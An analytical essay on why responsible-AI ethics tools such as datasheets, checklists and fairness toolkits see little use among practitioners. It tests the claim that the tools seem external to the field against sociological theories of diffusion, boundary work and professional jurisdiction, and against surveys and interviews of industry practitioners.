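# Why ethics tools that seem external to a technical field go unused, and how to build ones that practitioners treat as their own

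## The argument and where it comes from

Normative tools are instruments meant to bring ethical considerations into technical work, such as codes of conduct, checklists, document templates, software toolkits and workshops. Their intended users are practitioners, meaning the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers who do this work. Biology, nanotechnology and medicine all have such tools. Artificial intelligence (AI) has accumulated a large number within about a decade, many of them under the heading of responsible AI, the industry name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI systems.

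Much of this material has had little effect on what practitioners do. One explanation is that the tools seem external to the field they are supposed to guide, so practitioners do not see them as relevant. This explanation appeals to people who write ethics tools because it implies that they can fix the problem by writing better ones.

### Three tools and five principles

A datasheet for a dataset is about the simplest example. The makers of a training dataset use this standard form to record why they made it, what it contains and how they collected and processed the data, so that anyone who wants to train a model on it can judge whether it suits the purpose. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, presents the datasheet as ethics detailed enough for working engineers to use. The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI is a checklist that an expert group of the European Commission derived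 from its own ethics guidelines. Organisations work through it to identify the risks of their AI systems.

Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency, gives the start-ups it supports a framework with four levels. The top level consists of abstract principles, and the second of seven plainer instructions, such as "use data responsibly". The third level has questions for a team to discuss, such as whether the training data are appropriate for the intended use. The fourth has software, such as Python libraries that look for bias in data. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), some of whom helped to run the framework, describe it in *Operationalising AI ethics*.

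Its top level consists of the five principles that recur across AI ethics. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, treat them as demands on a system:

- Beneficence: the system should benefit people and the environment.
- Non-maleficence: it should be robust and secure, and so avoid doing harm.
- Autonomy: it should respect human values and leave people able to make informed decisions of their own.
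- Justice: it should be fair.
- Explicability, or explainability: people should be able to understand how it works, and someone should be accountable for it.

Four of the five principles come from medical ethics. The exception is explicability, which Morley and colleagues consider a second-order principle because much of its value lies in letting people check whether a system meets the other four.

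There is real agreement on these principles, but less than a list of five suggests. A review of 84 AI ethics documents found no single principle in all of them, and only five themes (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy) in more than half. The principles' medical origin may also mislead, because they are being put to a much stranger use in AI. Martins Martinho Bessa (2022), in *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, points out that medical professionals refer to the principles as common ground when they face a conflict. In AI, people hope to build the same principles into the design of a technology.

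### The Morley typology and the present stock of tools

None of the five principles specifies what a developer should do next. In 2019 Morley and colleagues looked for existing material that did. They drew a grid with the five principles down the side and seven stages of development along the top: the business case, design, gathering of training and test data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. They then searched academic databases and Google, and checked whether each of more than 1,000 results was relevant, gave a developer something to act on, and would carry over between industries. They reviewed 425 sources and placed what they found in the grid.

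The Morley typology, published in a journal in 2020, arranges ethics tools in a grid by ethical principle and stage of development. A developer worried about personal data can look along the non-maleficence row and find a step-by-step privacy impact assessment under design, code for reducing a dataset to what the task requires under data gathering, and a privacy audit procedure under monitoring. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025) counts 106 methods and tools in the typology.

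The tools were spread unevenly across the grid. Those for beneficence were almost entirely in the planning stages, while the widest choice was for explicability during testing, mostly statistical methods for explaining a model's output after the fact. Morley and colleagues suspected that explanation attracted so much work partly because it looked like a problem mathematics could solve. They also found that the tools lacked usability. The typology shows which tools are available, but a full cell is no evidence that anyone uses them.

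The supply of ethics tools has grown a good deal since. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, keeps a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the catalogue had 938 entries on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust marks, which are labels or certificates for AI that meets certain criteria.

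The figures 938 and 106 count different things, so they don't show a ninefold increase in ethics tools. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* uses "tool" for "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy". An automated process adds popular code repositories, and entries that nobody updates for two years drop out. In June 2026 the OECD added, among other items, a program that spots anomalies in the water use of Amazon's buildings and a benchmark for AI agents that manage customer relations. Few people would call either an ethics tool. The catalogue also leaves out checklists that companies keep private. We can safely conclude that there are hundreds of public tools and that the number is still growing, with new entries as late as 27 August 2026.

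### The externality claim and its three-moment history

Hladikova, Wang and Martinho start from the observation that this supply has had little effect on practice. They mention several barriers, including abstract language, poor accessibility and too little practical guidance. They also write that normative tools lack relatability because they are "presented as external entities with respect to particular domains of science and technology". They do not define relatability, but it most naturally means the degree to which practitioners recognise a tool as being about their own work.

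Hladikova and colleagues place their claim in a short history of AI ethics with three moments. In the first, governments, companies and researchers wrote principles, and more than 80 ethics guides were in circulation by mid-2019. In the second, named "from what to how" after the typology paper, researchers turned principles into practical methods and tools. Hladikova and colleagues see little sign that either moment changed technical practice. They propose a third, in which the community makes tools relatable and contextualised. Contextualising means rewriting general ethical guidance in the terms, tasks and trade-offs of one field. They try this on autonomous driving with their own tool.

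This sequence is loose as history. Researchers proposed datasheets in 2018, and Morley and colleagues were already collecting practical tools when the OECD's member countries agreed on their AI principles in May 2019. The third moment is a programme rather than a period that has already happened. More importantly, the sequence implies that once ethicists had dealt with abstraction, the remaining fault was a lack of fit with particular fields. But if the tools of the second moment were simply hard to use, the next step would be to make them easier to use, and a general-purpose tool with good instructions might be enough.

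### Where the claim comes from

Hladikova and colleagues cite a single source for the sentence about external entities, the 2021 paper by Morley and colleagues, which draws on six interviews and a survey of 54 practitioners. The 2021 paper does not state the claim in those terms, though two passages come close. In one, Morley and colleagues urge researchers to make AI ethics "relatable" to practitioners and the public. But their concern there is abstraction, and they propose asking plainer questions, such as whether a product is the right solution for the problem.

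The other passage describes an interviewee who thought of ethics as "something else to do". In context, this is at least as much a complaint about workload as about externality, since an additional task takes attention and resources. Morley and colleagues suggest putting ethical prompts into the software that teams already use to manage projects, so that an ethics review becomes as ordinary as a code review. When they explain directly why ethics guides had so little impact, they cite the large number of guides, the lack of systems for checking compliance and, above all, how abstract the guides were.

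A second attribution has the same problem. Hladikova and colleagues say they agree with Morley on five requirements for AI ethics, the last being that it "reflects the language and tensions in particular fields". The corresponding list in the 2021 paper has six items, four of which match. It does not include the requirement about language and tensions, which is the one that matters for contextualisation.

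The 2022 thesis is the other possible source of the argument. Its author, Martins Martinho Bessa, usually publishes as Andreia Martinho and is the third author of the 2025 paper, which cites the thesis for the premise that AI ethics should work on relatability and contextualisation. The thesis clearly supports contextualisation. In the opening chapter, Martins Martinho Bessa argues that AI now serves many fields with different risks, conflicting interests and social preferences, so ethical work has to fit the context. The closing chapter comes closer to the idea of externality, with the remark that normative work often reaches developers as "a top-down set of guidelines, checklists, or standards" and the worry that the European Assessment List encourages box-ticking. Neither chapter mentions external entities or relatability. The "top-down" complaint is about who gives the orders, and a tool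 imposed from above can still be entirely about the developer's own work.

In a related argument from 2019, Hagendorff drew on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to claim that social systems such as business and science each follow their own logic and are slow to accept intervention from outside it. This is a stronger claim than the earlier one about relatability, because if the resistance lies in the industry's commercial logic, rewriting a checklist in engineers' vocabulary will not remove it.

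The claim that ethics tools go unused because they seem external therefore looks like Hladikova and colleagues' own synthesis. Other papers make related arguments, but the claim does not appear to rest on an earlier finding. It may still be true, but the citation given for it cannot show that it is. The evidence has to come from studies of how practitioners respond to tools.

### The argument step by step

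Hladikova and colleagues make the claim in one sentence and do not set out the steps. A fair reconstruction runs as follows:

1. Many normative tools exist, but practitioners rarely use them in ordinary work.
2. The tools reach practitioners as something from outside their field.
3. Practitioners are less likely to see a tool as being about their own work when it reaches them in that way.
4. Practitioners are less likely to use a tool that they do not see as being about their own work.
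5. So the external character of the tools is one cause of their low use.
6. Contextualisation makes a tool look more like part of the field, and does not create some new obstacle of its own.
7. So practitioners will use contextualised tools more.

Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't establish how often ethics tools go unused because they seem external, and this could explain very little of the disuse.

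Most of the difficulty sits in the word "external", which can refer to at least four things:

- the maker, when ethicists or officials wrote the tool and people in the field did not;
- the language, when the tool speaks of autonomy and dignity to people who speak of test sets and error rates;
- the place in the workflow, when using the tool is a separate task before or after the real work;
- the authority, when a regulator, a head office or an ethics board stands behind the tool, and not the practitioners' own team or profession.

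A tool can be external to a field in one way but not in others. Engineers may build a large technology company's fairness toolkit and describe it in the language of statistics, but it can still require a separate step that no project plan has room for. Trust marks have a similar workflow problem. Papademas and colleagues found that they mostly address validation and monitoring, after a team has built the system, so the team encounters ethics as an inspection.

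The premise that ethics tools come from outside the field is doubtful when applied to the language many of them use. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), an analysis of AI ethics toolkits, found that they largely frame ethics as technical work for individual technical practitioners, even while calling for the involvement of many other people. It recommends that toolkits embrace the non-technical side of the work and help practitioners deal with people from other backgrounds, which is the opposite of making the tools more relatable to engineers. If toolkits that already use engineers' language go unused as well, foreign vocabulary cannot be the main reason.

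Data protection is a counterexample to the claim that ethics tools go unused when their authority comes from outside the field. The law imposes it, yet privacy and security were the principles that respondents to the 2021 survey most often said their companies followed. Several interviewees in that study said they would prefer enforceable standards, provided that these made ethics relatable and actionable.

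Who made a tool probably matters because it affects what researchers call epistemic trust, which is how far practitioners consider an ethics intervention, its facilitators and its content credible and worth engaging with seriously. The maker's identity is at best a rough indicator of that trust, since an outsider can earn it and an insider can lack it.

"Use", like "external", needs a careful definition. Awareness is knowing that a tool exists, approval is thinking well of it, adoption is using it in ordinary work, and effect is a change in what practitioners decide or build because of it. None of these guarantees the next. In the small pilot by Hladikova and colleagues, all nine respondents called the tool relatable, but only three answered yes when asked about adoption. Adoption can also have no effect, as when a team fills in a datasheet for every dataset it owns and then trains exactly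 the models it had planned.

High adoption can even be a bad sign. A tool may spread because an organisation has absorbed it into its existing goals, so that it no longer challenges them. This problem, usually called co-optation, makes it much less certain that relatable tools improve decisions than that they get adopted. The reconstructed argument covers only adoption.

### Rival explanations

Low use has other possible causes, and four of them do not depend on practitioners seeing a tool as foreign.

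Cost and time come up throughout the literature. Participants in the 2021 study by Morley and colleagues found the extra time and money hard to justify. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, lists among the known obstacles a lack of resources for tasks such as collecting better evaluation datasets.

Weak incentives are a separate problem from cost, because a company will accept a cost that brings a return. Ethical design often brings no clear return, and according to *Minimum Viable Ethics*, product teams and ethics teams have different incentives. Hagendorff adds that businesses often put speed above everything else and that skipping ethics is the easiest course.

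Practitioners may not know that the tools exist, or they may not know what ethical practice requires of them. In 2019 Morley and colleagues guessed that good methods existed in the academic literature but had not reached companies. One interviewee in 2021 said of doing the right thing that "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". Hagendorff notes that engineers receive no systematic education in ethics.

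The last rival explanation is that practitioners lack the authority to act on what they find. A practitioner may know the tool, like it and have time to use it, but still be unable to delay a launch when it reveals a problem. Interviewees in 2021 stressed that individuals who feel responsible risk retaliation and burnout without backing from senior leadership.

The explanations can all be partly true at once, but they lead to different expectations:

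| Explanation | What practitioners would tend to report | What should raise adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | "This is not about my work" | Rewriting the tool for one field, with its length, cost and backing unchanged |
| Cost and time | "We have no room for this" | A shorter or cheaper tool, in whatever language |
| Weak incentives | "Nobody rewards this" | A legal duty or a customer's demand, even for a foreign-looking tool |
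| Lack of knowledge | "I had not heard of it" or "I do not know how" | Publicity, training and worked examples |
| Lack of authority | "I found a problem and could not act on it" | Senior backing and protection for those who speak up |

Real interventions seldom change only one thing. Moving an ethics prompt into a team's project software makes it both less external to the workflow and easier to use, so either change could explain a rise in adoption. Worked examples from a practitioner's own field supply missing knowledge as well as familiar language. Evidence for externality in particular would have to come from cases where a tool's presentation changed but the effort of using it, the incentives and the power to act on its results stayed roughly the same.

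## Why practitioners might refuse a tool from outside

Three older sociological theories could explain why practitioners would reject a tool that might help them because it comes from outside, a question Hladikova and colleagues leave unanswered. Everett Rogers's work on how innovations spread implies that people pass over those that don't fit their habits and values. Thomas Gieryn's work on the boundaries of science suggests that people shut out anything that threatens their standing or exposes them to blame. Andrew Abbott's theory of professions suggests that they resist tools that would hand their decisions to somebody else. None of these theories is about ethics tools, so applying them here takes some extrapolation.

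### Compatibility with existing work

Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, lists five attributes that affect how fast people adopt something new: its advantage over what it replaces, its compatibility, its complexity, whether people can try it on a small scale, and whether others can see the results. In the studies Rogers reviewed, the five together explained between 49 and 87 percent of the variation in the speed of adoption. These attributes are measured as potential users perceive them, so a designer's belief that a tool is simple or useful doesn't speed its adoption if users disagree.

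Compatibility is the degree to which people perceive an innovation as consistent with their values, past experience and needs. American farmers adopted soil conservation very slowly because they valued high production and thought the two conflicted. Farmers in a Colombian community followed their past experience with manure and put chemical fertiliser directly on top of their potato seed, which damaged the seed and gave the fertiliser a bad reputation.

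For ethics tools, the most important senses of "external" are language and place in the workflow. On this theory, adoption should rise if designers rewrite a checklist in terms of test sets and error rates and put it into software the team already has open. The two farming cases suggest limits to this. Soil conservation was unpopular because of what farmers had to give up, and a better-worded leaflet would probably not have helped much. A team that values fast releases may object to an ethics review for the same reason, however it is worded. Familiarity can also mislead, as it did with the fertiliser. If a fairness checklist looks like an ordinary software test, a team may run it once, record a pass and move on.

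If designers improved a tool's wording and placement without changing the effort of using it, and adoption did not rise, that would be evidence against compatibility as an explanation. Timing matters in such a study, since people who have used a checklist for a year may call it compatible simply because they are used to it. Rogers recommends asking people how they perceive an innovation before or while they decide whether to adopt it.

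Rogers also argues that preventive innovations, which people adopt to avoid something bad that might happen later, spread slowly because their benefit comes at an unknown time and is hard to demonstrate. Seat belts, insurance and soil conservation are examples. Most ethics tools seem to belong in this group, since a team that avoids building a discriminatory model has no visible result to show afterwards. Even a tool that fits well may therefore spread slowly.

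Much of this evidence comes from commercial farmers in the United States, who could decide for themselves what to plant. An engineer usually can't decide alone whether the team will use a checklist. Rogers expects adoption to be slower when an organisation has to decide, and slower still as more people take part in the decision.

### Boundary work

On the compatibility account, practitioners notice that a tool fits poorly. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, describes a more active process called boundary work, in which scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to mark other activities as non-science. He focused on how they do this in public when they want money, authority or freedom from interference.

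Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall described science as empirical and practically useful when he was competing with the Church. To distinguish it from the work of engineers and craftsmen, whom many Britons credited with the country's technical progress, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of dishonesty, because science has all of these characteristics. Tyndall emphasized the ones that best separated science from the rival he faced.

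Gieryn argues that a profession is likely to draw a boundary around its work when it wants to expand into territory that others claim, exclude rivals as amateurs or frauds, or protect its autonomy by placing blame outside the profession. The last is the most relevant to ethics tools. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether open publication helped the Soviet military. The panel separated basic research in universities from the technology that other people made with it, and concluded that the leaks came almost entirely from the technology side, so it saw no need for controls on most university research. Yet the same report treated basic research as essential to technological progress when it hinted that the government should fund more of it.

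If engineers behave like the scientists Gieryn studied, they may place a tool outside their field because accepting it would make them answerable for harm. The externality argument, which assumes that practitioners find a tool irrelevant because it comes from outside, may then have cause and effect reversed. Practitioners might be sincere in saying that fairness is a policy question. Whether they are right about what belongs to engineering is a separate, philosophical question.

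Who made the tool matters most here, because practitioners can easily classify an outsider's tool as someone else's business. The theory predicts higher adoption when respected engineers issue the tool, or when its advocates present an ethical failure as a technical one. The sociologist Erin Cech presents a failure this way in an interview with the National Society of Professional Engineers, NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014). She describes a laboratory developing software to recognise facial expressions. When high school students visited, one of them noticed that the software did not work on black people. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to test it on darker skin. Cech calls this "bad engineering" as well as exclusion, which makes the problem part of engineers' own work.

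Practitioners can also adopt a tool's content while excluding the people who proposed it. In the early nineteenth century, Edinburgh's anatomists kept the phrenologist George Combe out of the city's scientific institutions. Physiological psychology still absorbed some phrenological ideas, but Combe remained unwelcome. Engineers might similarly adopt fairness metrics and continue to regard ethicists as outsiders.

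Boundary work would look doubtful as an explanation if practitioners responded to a tool in the same way whether ethicists or engineers had signed it. If they responded differently, they might be defending the boundary, or they might simply trust a fellow engineer's knowledge more. A better test is whether the boundary moves with practitioners' interests. Gieryn's account would gain support if the same team called fairness a core part of its engineering when it applied for funding and a matter for the lawyers after a complaint.

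### Jurisdiction

Tyndall also lost a dispute over expertise. From 1866 he advised the British government's Board of Trade on lighting the country's lighthouses, which engineers had traditionally handled. He wanted more fundamental research and complained that the engineers had closed their minds to innovation from outside. Gieryn reports that the Board ignored his recommendations in favor of the engineers', and that Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882. The engineers may have been closed-minded, as Tyndall thought, but they also already held the authority to decide, and his advice threatened it.

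Abbott's 1988 book *The System of Professions* makes disputes of this kind central to what a profession is. According to a 2019 review of the same title, Abbott sees professions as competing for jurisdiction, the recognised right to handle a certain kind of problem. Many occupations fight over territory, but professions differ in that they can extend their abstract knowledge to new kinds of problem and then claim those problems as "their own proper work". New technology often starts the competition by weakening one profession's hold on a problem or creating a problem that nobody yet owns. One profession may then take territory from another, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or the two may divide the work between them, as lawyers and accountants did.

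AI ethics looks like unsettled territory of this sort, since ethicists, lawyers and engineers can all claim some of it. The authority behind a tool therefore matters, above all who decides what happens once someone has filled it in. If an ethics office can use a team's answers to stop a release, the team loses that decision, and the theory predicts that it will resist the tool however well it is worded. Clear wording might even increase the resistance by making the transfer of power more obvious. If the team keeps the decision, the same questions could enlarge its jurisdiction, because engineers would now determine whether a system is fair.

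Abbott's history of librarianship suggests another source of resistance. Cataloguing was once a specialist skill, but after librarians codified it, the work passed to clerical staff. A checklist also codifies judgement, so experienced engineers and ethicists could object to it even if they agree with every item.

If teams adopted a tool just as readily when an outside office had a veto as when they made the final decision themselves, that would count against the jurisdictional account. The theory is hard to test without a direct comparison like this. According to the review, Abbott's model has a great many variables and no formula for weighting them, so it may indicate where a dispute will break out but not who will win. For example, companies report following data protection rules, although the authority behind those rules comes from outside the field. A defender of the theory could reply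 that the law had settled who decides, which may be true, but the defender could have explained widespread defiance just as easily.

### Cech's engineering students

Boundary work and jurisdiction both depend on practitioners having a sense of what their job includes, which they may acquire during training. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, surveyed 326 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts, Olin College and Smith College. Cech asked them how important three things are to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. A fourth measure, social consciousness, combined four questions about personal values, such as the importance of improving society and helping people in need.

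The students answered the survey in their first year and again in their third or fourth. Those who took engineering jobs answered once more 18 months after graduation. Concern for public welfare fell on all four measures and was still lower at the last survey, as Cech told NSPE.

An earlier paper from the same project, Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, gives the size of the change for 245 students who entered in 2003 and stayed in engineering:

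| Measure | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines (1 to 5) | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| The three career measures combined (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 3.89 | −0.46 |
| Social consciousness (1 to 4) | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

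The later survey was in the third year for the career measures and the fourth for social consciousness.

Cech attributes the decline to a "culture of disengagement" with three supporting beliefs. Depoliticisation is the belief that social concerns are irrelevant to real engineering and that engineers should set them aside. Technical-social dualism is the belief that technical and social skills are separate and that social skills are less valuable. Meritocratic ideology is the belief that people succeed through talent and effort, which makes it seem unnecessary for engineers to address disadvantage. This culture is closely linked to boundary work. Cech writes that public welfare considerations may "get defined out of engineering problems" (2014, quoted in Glessmer, 2025, *Currently reading Cech (2014) "Culture of disengagement in engineering education?"*).

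The survey only partly supports this interpretation. The measure of professional and ethical responsibilities, which is the closest to the place of ethics in an engineer's role, fell the least. Third-year students still rated these responsibilities above 4 out of 5, so they still saw ethics as part of the profession. Most of the decline in the combined score came from the question about how people use machines, which a student could easily read as a question about usability.

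Cech also asked students how much their programmes emphasised ethical and social issues, a broad education and the policy implications of engineering. In the 2010 analysis, students who perceived less emphasis in their first year tended to decline more in the combined career score and in social consciousness. Cech describes this relationship as causal, but the same students reported both their beliefs and the perceived emphasis, and those who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to notice it in their courses. The relationship was also weak. Even with gender and school included alongside emphasis, the statistical models explained only about 5 percent of the variation in how much students changed. Perceived emphasis did not significantly predict changes in how students rated professional and ethical responsibilities.

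Cech's study had no comparison group of students in other subjects, so the decline may have little to do with engineering. In remarks on a website of UMBC, a university in Maryland, Cech acknowledged that young adults may simply become more cynical, but added that engineering education should then be counteracting it. A later longitudinal survey by Howland, Jesiek and Claussen (2024) found that engineering students' social consciousness held steady, so the decline may not be typical.

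Cech's work makes it plausible that some practitioners leave university less interested in the social side of their work than when they arrived. It does not show that they regard ethics as someone else's job, and it does not cover whether they use ethics tools. The career questions may not measure values, because a student who comes to rate the consequences of technology as less important to a successful career may still care about them, and may have learned what employers reward.

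### Time and credit

According to the incentive explanation, practitioners neglect ethics tools because nobody gives them time or credit for using them. On this view, none of the four senses of "external" matters in itself, although a separate step in the workflow does take time. A team with no spare hours would ignore even a tool that engineers wrote in their own technical language, but it would fill in a foreign-looking form if managers set aside an afternoon for it and counted it in performance reviews.

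Rogers offers some support for the incentive explanation from research on family planning programmes, where payments increased adoption. He also warns that people who adopt something partly for a payment have less reason to continue with it. One test is therefore whether practitioners keep using a tool after the reward ends. Most should stop if incentives alone explain their use, but they should continue if they have come to regard the tool as part of their work. It would also count against the incentive explanation if teams with enough time and credit did not use a tool, or if teams with neither adopted it once someone had rewritten it.

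Fit and reward may work together, however. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches attributed about 30 percent of the variation in American farmers' adoption of hybrid corn to its profitability, and argued that social factors would cancel out in the long run. Sociologists replied with a study of hybrid sorghum in Kansas, where compatibility had mattered more than profitability. In 1980 another economist reanalysed the corn data and concluded that the two are complements, a view Rogers treats as close to a consensus.

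If the same holds for ethics tools, it is harder to isolate the effect of seeming external by changing only a tool's presentation. A team with no time might ignore a tool even if its wording improves, and giving the team more time might not help if the tool makes no sense to them. A researcher who tried either change alone could wrongly conclude that it never matters.

### A checklist for a data team

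Suppose a bank's data team builds a model that ranks loan applications. The bank's ethics office sends the team a checklist of twenty questions to answer before each release, including whether the system respects applicants' dignity. The office reads the answers and can delay the release. After six months, the team has returned one mostly blank form.

If the problem is compatibility, the team does not know how to answer a question about dignity, and the form sits in a system they never otherwise open. If it is boundary work, the team would say that fair lending is a policy matter, which also protects the data scientists from blame if the model rejects the wrong people. If it is jurisdiction, they understand the form and see that an honest answer would allow another department to stop their release. If it is incentives, the team has a release every two weeks and nobody has ever asked about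 the form in a performance review.

The bank could make one change at a time and watch what happens:

| Change to the checklist | Compatibility | Boundary work | Jurisdiction | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the questions in the team's terms and in its release software, with the same time needed to answer | Adoption rises | Small rise at most | No rise | No rise |
| Keep the text, but have the bank's senior data scientists issue it | Small rise at most | Adoption rises | No rise while the ethics office can delay releases | No rise |
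| Keep the text, but let the team make the release decision | No rise | Some rise, if the team feels less exposed to blame | Adoption rises | No rise |
| Keep the text, but allow two hours per release and count the work in reviews | No rise | No rise | No rise | Adoption rises |

Actual results would be less clear-cut than these predictions. Boundary work and jurisdiction overlap in the third row, because a team that keeps its decisions also keeps its autonomy. A team might also refuse for several of these reasons at once, and then no single change would have much effect. The table also covers only adoption, and a team can adopt a tool without changing what it releases.

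All four accounts explain the blank form equally well. They predict what would change it, but they cannot show which mechanism is at work in a real team.

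## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies that asked practitioners about their use of ethics tools. It found that since about 2023 practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI and make more use of guidelines, documentation and software toolkits, so it is out of date to say simply that ethics tools go unused. But throughout the literature, practitioners repeatedly complain that the tools are too general, that they lack the training to use them, and that companies give the work low priority.

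### The 161 studies

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew. They searched computer science databases by keyword, searched databases such as PubMed for work from other disciplines, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that studied people who work on AI in industry. They excluded papers that presented a tool without involving practitioners.

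Most of the evidence is practitioners' own testimony. Interviews were by far the most common method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 papers used surveys, with an average of 201 respondents, and 26 used workshops of about a dozen people. Some papers used more than one method. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people while they work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

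The participants are also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues count 130 papers with participants from the United States, 62 with participants from the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, and only 9 with participants from Asia. They later give the American share as 38.42 percent, which does not match these counts, but the sample is lopsided either way. Several studies of Asian practitioners found more enthusiasm for technological progress and less interest in ethics, so the industry worldwide may take ethics tools less seriously than the review suggests.

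Most of the studies are about older kinds of machine learning, such as predictive systems, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

All nine authors have published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft makes one of the toolkits whose growing use they report. This is a reason for some caution about the good news, although the authors are also frank about companies' failings.

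### The picture before 2023

Studies from 2019 to 2022 often describe developers who had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked. Some believed their work raised no ethical issues. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers considered ethics important in principle but "detached from the current issues of the field", which is close to the externality claim. It is a better source for the claim than the one Hladikova and colleagues cite, but it is about ethics in general, and a developer could find ethics remote and still be comfortable using a particular tool.

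*Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), a set of case studies from industry, suggests how this detachment might arise. The developers felt accountable for programming errors and had ways of dealing with them. One said, "I aim to make error free software". They also had some worries about the social effects of their systems, but no means of addressing them. They thought of harm only as physical harm, which they felt their systems could not cause.

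This may be boundary work as Gieryn described it, but people may also stop seeing a problem as theirs when they have no way to solve it. In that case, ethics would seem external partly because developers lacked usable tools, and the externality argument would be based on mistaking an effect for a cause.

Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 practitioners in the same period. They recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists and relied on people to pass the link on. They also interviewed six people, all in the UK. Ninety-one percent of the survey respondents said that designing AI products ethically was very important.

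Far fewer had anything to help them do it. Only 13 percent had used ethical design specifications, while 28 percent said they would find them useful. The gap was smaller for codes of conduct, which a fifth of respondents had access to and 24 percent said would be useful. Morley and colleagues concluded that the AI ethics community was not yet meeting practitioners' needs, especially for practical resources.

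In a sample of this size, however, 13 and 28 percent are about 7 and 15 people. Nearly all the respondents thought ethical design very important, but only 28 percent said that specifications for it would help. A better supply of tools might not have made much difference to this group.

### Rising awareness and use

In the earlier studies, for example, teams that tested for fairness at all usually did so because one person cared about it or because outsiders had already complained. Several studies published since 2023 describe established in-house procedures for fairness testing, and some developers now test out of habit.

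Before 2022, few practitioners knew of software toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360, which measure how a model treats different groups of people. Practitioners in later studies use such toolkits to audit products. Documenting models and data has also become more common, and some practitioners now have it in their performance targets.

These findings don't show how widely the tools are used. Deng and colleagues give no overall adoption rate and could hardly have calculated one from such different samples. Companies have also created many dedicated responsible AI jobs since the earlier studies, and people in those jobs probably make up a larger share of the later samples. Reported use could therefore have risen even if the average engineer's habits hadn't changed.

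Researchers can partly address this problem by interviewing the same people twice. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) interviewed AI developers in 2020 and again in 2023. Vaast counts 55 interviews in the first round and 43 in the second. Deng and colleagues describe the second round as a return to the same 26 practitioners, so perhaps 26 people took part in both. These practitioners perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of responsible AI work.

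A change in who was answering can't explain that result. But the practitioners were describing attitudes around them, which can change a good deal before anybody uses a checklist. Tools also can't settle every dilemma. Developers often face reasonable arguments for opposing courses of action, which is Vaast's own subject, and a developer who understands a tool perfectly may still not know what to do.

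Familiarity with ethical principles also varies by role. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Product managers and requirements analysts, who decide what a system should do, were more familiar than most with ethical principles. Software testers and security and privacy specialists were less familiar, except with data protection and privacy. This could be a problem for any tool that relies on testers to look for bias.

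Baldwin and colleagues also found that respondents from the UK and the European Economic Area were less familiar with most principles than North Americans were, whereas Deng and colleagues report that studies of European practitioners show consistently higher awareness. The two findings may be compatible, because Europeans seem to have learned from legislation about the subjects it covers and not much else. European practitioners in the review often traced their awareness to data protection law, and Europeans in the survey were behind on most principles but not on data protection, privacy or the European Union's AI Act.

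Most evidence about use comes from practitioners' own accounts. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) instead looked for open-source fairness projects and found 62. Judging by recent activity, such as code changes, developers were actively maintaining only 20 of them. This fits the idea that many tools attract little interest, but maintenance is a poor measure of use. People can keep using a finished program for years, and one popular toolkit could have more users than all the abandoned ones combined.

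### What practitioners complain about

Deng and colleagues give rough counts for the three most common complaints:

| Complaint | Papers, out of 161 | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners lack knowledge or training | More than 120 | Lack of knowledge |
| Companies give the work low priority | More than 120 | Cost and time, weak incentives, lack of authority |
| Tools are too abstract or fit the work poorly | More than 100 | Externality, in language or place in the workflow |

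The table counts the papers that mention each barrier, so externality's last place doesn't mean it matters least. A paper counts once whether two interviewees or a thousand survey respondents reported the problem. A small annoyance found in every company would therefore have a higher count than a problem that stopped all use in a few companies. The counts also depend on what researchers ask, since people asked to try out a toolkit will naturally report its faults.

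The complaints also overlap heavily, and practitioners, or at least the researchers who interview them, usually give more than one reason. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention low priority and more than 120 mention a lack of knowledge, so at least 81 must mention both. By the same arithmetic, at least 61 papers report both low priority and poorly fitting tools.

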